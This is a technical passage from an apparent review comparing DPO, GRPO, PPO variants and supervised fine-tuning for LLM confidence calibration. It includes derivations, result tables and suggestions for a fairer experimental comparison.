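Xie and colleagues attribute DPO's lower ECE to its higher accuracy, and the results on the four labeling tasks fit this explanation well. If a model is almost certain of everything, its ECE is close to its error rate. On BoolQ, the error rate was 12.3% and the ECE 0.120 after GRPO, compared with 10.8% and 0.105 after DPO. DPO's ECE was lower on these tasks because the DPO-trained model made fewer errors while its confidence stayed near 100%.

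DPO's drop in AUROC comes almost entirely from GSM8K. Without that task, DPO and GRPO both average 0.811, and the original model averages 0.812. The DPO pairs for GSM8K answers used an empty string as the rejected reply. Such pairs teach the model to prefer a solution over an empty reply, which it already did, and they give it no contrast between right and wrong reasoning. This may have contributed to the drop, although the pairs for TriviaQA answers had the same flaw, and AUROC there rose slightly without documents and fell only slightly with them. The result is weak evidence about how DPO would perform with better pairs.

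### Why DPO and GRPO sharpen the probabilities

The training objectives explain the overconfidence. Suppose a certain kind of answer is right 60% of the time and the model can't tell which ones are right. "Yes" is then the correct verdict for 60% of these answers in the self-evaluation data. The supervised loss is lowest when the model gives "Yes" a probability of 60%, which is the calibrated value.

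With DPO, 60% of the pairs prefer "Yes" to "No" and the rest prefer the reverse. In terms of the gain *g* defined earlier, the loss is lowest when σ(β[*g*(Yes) − *g*(No)]) equals 0.6, so

$$g(\text{Yes}) - g(\text{No}) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{0.6}{0.4}$$

Xie and colleagues set β to 0.05, which makes the right-hand side about 8.1. At this optimum, training has multiplied the odds of "Yes" by e^8.1, or roughly 3,300. A model that started at even odds would end up giving "Yes" a probability of 99.97%. Even if "Yes" were correct only 55% of the time, the probability would reach 98%. With β at 1, the model in the first example would end at exactly 60%. DPO's probabilities become so extreme because β is usually small.

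A right-or-wrong reward has the same effect. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, "Yes" gets an average reward of 0.6 and "No" gets 0.4, so the model maximizes its reward by always writing "Yes". Under both methods, the ideal probability of writing "Yes" is near 0 when the answer is probably wrong and near 1 when it is probably right.

The TriviaQA results show this switch. Xie and colleagues sorted the answers by confidence and divided them into ten equal groups. These are the two middle groups:

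| Training | Fifth group: actual share right | Confidence | Sixth group: actual share right | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 1.00 | 59% | 1.00 |
| Supervised | 44% | 0.46 | 64% | 0.64 |
| GRPO | 44% | 0.01 | 67% | 0.96 |
| DPO | 42% | 0.29 | 62% | 1.00 |

After training with GRPO and DPO, the model could usefully judge which answers were more likely right than wrong. But a user who wants only answers with at least a 90% chance of being right can't get them by raising the threshold, because the sixth group already passes.

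The comparison matched the number of training steps but not the data or compute. Each supervised step used 32 examples and each DPO step used 16 pairs, while GRPO had to generate eight replies to every prompt. More importantly, the comparison does not show how DPO and GRPO differ when the training objective includes confidence. RLCR also uses GRPO, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA.

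### When only one of the models reasons

Yaldiz and colleagues reached a similar result with three sizes of Qwen3, but did not run DPO. They trained separate models for multiple-choice questions and content moderation, with 500 examples each, and tested each model on the dataset its training examples came from and on one new dataset. They measured confidence as the probability of the token that gives the final choice. The table averages results over the four test sets.

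| Training | 1.7B: accuracy | ECE | 4B: accuracy | ECE | 8B: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 0.22 | 80.1% | 0.19 | 84.4% | 0.14 |
| Supervised | 76.9% | 0.07 | 85.7% | 0.07 | 87.0% | 0.05 |
| GRPO | 81.9% | 0.17 | 87.8% | 0.12 | 88.3% | 0.11 |
| GRPO with a calibration term | 82.7% | 0.11 | 87.5% | 0.08 | 88.8% | 0.06 |

Supervised fine-tuning had a lower ECE than plain GRPO in all 12 combinations of model and test set, and GRPO had higher accuracy in 11. The accuracy gap narrowed from five points for the smallest model to about one for the largest.

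The comparison is seriously confounded because the GRPO models wrote out their reasoning before choosing, while the supervised models chose immediately. As noted earlier, reasoning by itself can push the probability of the final token close to 1.

Yaldiz and colleagues generated 64 replies per question from the untrained models, and between 94.6% and 99.9% of the final choices had a probability above 0.99. They then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different choice. The model switched its choice in at least 92% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The final token's probability therefore measures how clearly the reasoning points to a choice, and is a poor measure of whether the choice is right.

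Their results could come from the training method, from the reasoning or from both. A GRPO run without reasoning, or a supervised run on the model's own reasoning, would separate the two. In Xie and colleagues' labeling tasks, the model outputs the label directly and GRPO still left it overconfident, which suggests that reasoning isn't the whole cause.

The last row of the table shows that online training can also fix much of the problem. Yaldiz and colleagues removed the GRPO update from the final token and trained that token with a supervised loss. The target is 100% probability for the model's choice when that choice is right, and equal probability for every option when it is wrong.

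These targets leave some overconfidence by design. If a choice has chance *p* of being right and there are *K* options, the average target for it is

$$p + \frac{1-p}{K}$$

When the model has two options and a 70% chance of being right, the target confidence is 85%, which is 0.15 too high. On the OpenAI Moderation set, where the 8B model was right 88% of the time, this excess would average about 0.06, and the measured expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.07. A target based on the success rate might improve calibration further.

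### Calibrated rewards for PPO and DPO

Leng and colleagues had earlier studied why language models overstate their confidence. They compared one model before and after PPO and another before and after DPO, both trained on general human preferences. Both models stated high confidence more often after training. The researchers then gave reward models two copies of the same reply that differed only in the stated confidence. The reward models usually gave a higher score to the copy with higher confidence, even when the reply was bad.

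They tried two remedies. PPO-M retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during training:

$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})\,(c - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the score of the reply with its stated confidence removed, $\bar{r}$ is a running average of recent scores, and *c* is the stated confidence. High confidence raises the reward for replies that score above this average and lowers it for replies that score below.

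The table averages six question sets for Llama 3 8B when it answers without reasoning.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, before PPO | 51.5% | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| PPO | 54.1% | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| PPO with prompts that ask for confidence | 53.8% | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 54.4% | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 53.6% | 0.33 | 0.54 |

The third and fourth rows are the cleanest comparison because PPO-M uses the same prompts and algorithm and changes only the reward model. ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.37. Both runs were online, so the entire difference comes from what was rewarded.

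The ranking of answers stayed close to chance in every row, so most of the improvement came from lower confidence overall. This fits the PPO-C reward, which is linear in *c*. The model does best by stating 0 or 1, depending on whether it expects an above-average score, and has no incentive to state a value in between, such as 0.7. Neither remedy uses reference answers, so "good" means only that a reward model or a human preferred the reply.

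Leng and colleagues also put the PPO-M idea directly into the DPO loss and called the result CDPO. If $r(y)$ is β times the gain *g*(*y*), the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big) - w\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(y_w, \text{high}) - r(y_w, \text{low})\big) + \log\sigma\big(r(y_l, \text{low}) - r(y_l, \text{high})\big)\Big]$$

The first term is ordinary DPO. The bracketed terms, weighted by *w*, compare two copies of each reply, one with high confidence attached and one with low. CDPO reportedly had a lower ECE than standard DPO without losing accuracy, but this doesn't settle whether it works better than PPO-M. PPO-M's reward model and CDPO learn from the same kind of confidence pairs, so training both methods from one starting model on the same data would be a useful comparison of offline and online training.

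### The same confidence target for both methods

Of the comparisons found in a limited search, LoVeC comes closest to giving DPO and GRPO the same task. A separate model checks each sentence of a long answer against evidence and scores it from 0 to 10. The trained model is meant to state that score as its confidence.

For DPO, the original model writes an answer and the checker scores it. The preferred and rejected replies both contain this answer, but the preferred reply has the checker's scores and the rejected reply has different, random scores. The model first learns the format by supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies. For GRPO, the current model writes both the answer and the scores, and the checker grades every new sentence. The main reward is logarithmic, with smaller rewards for format and informativeness.

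The two versions use the same model, checker and format, but they train the model toward different targets. Suppose that for a certain kind of sentence the checker gives 10 in 60% of cases and 0 in the other 40%. The expected logarithmic reward is highest when the model states the average, 6. In the DPO pairs, 6 is never the preferred score because the checker never gives it. Since 10 is preferred to 0 more often than the reverse, the pairs train the model to state 10. DPO also doesn't distinguish between a score that is off by one and a score that is off by ten. If GRPO produced better calibration in such a comparison, the reason could be its graded reward rather than its fresh replies.

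GRPO has a possible flaw of its own, which could distort a comparison in DPO's favor. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) reports that when the reward is a logarithmic or Brier score, standard GRPO's advantages are biased because they are divided by the group's standard deviation.

| | If right | If wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier reward for stating 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Brier reward for stating 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
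| Standard GRPO advantage for stating 0.7 | −1 | +1 | −0.4 |
| Standard GRPO advantage for stating 0.9 | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

The honest confidence has the better average reward, but standard GRPO reinforces the higher confidence. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards turns a small gain and a large loss into numbers of the same size, so the more frequent outcome determines which confidence is reinforced. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* found this bias in simulations with a true chance of 0.7 and groups of 1,000. It predicts that other proper scoring rules will also cause overconfidence, but doesn't prove it. Damani and colleagues avoid the problem in RLCR by leaving out the division. In real groups the answers usually differ, so the bias may be weaker than in this example.

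Results for one online method don't carry over to another. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, RLCR's stated confidences collapsed toward extreme values, while DCPO's were spread more evenly and its training updates were steadier. How well a DPO model compares might therefore depend on which online method it is tested against.

None of the comparisons in this section matches DPO and GRPO on both confidence target and compute. A study that did so could start every run from one checkpoint and compare DPO on fixed pairs, DPO on refreshed pairs, and GRPO without the division. It would need several random seeds per method, equal GPU-hours including labeling, and test results for accuracy and for the ECE and AUROC of the stated confidence.

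In such a study, DPO and GRPO have the same best confidence to learn if the preferred reply in each pair is the one whose confidence is closer to the answer's success rate over many samples. When the answer is right 70% of the time, a confidence of 0.7 then beats 0.9 in every pair. The more obvious method, sampling two replies and preferring the one with the higher Brier reward, repeats the error in the table above because 0.9 beats 0.7 in 70% of the pairs.
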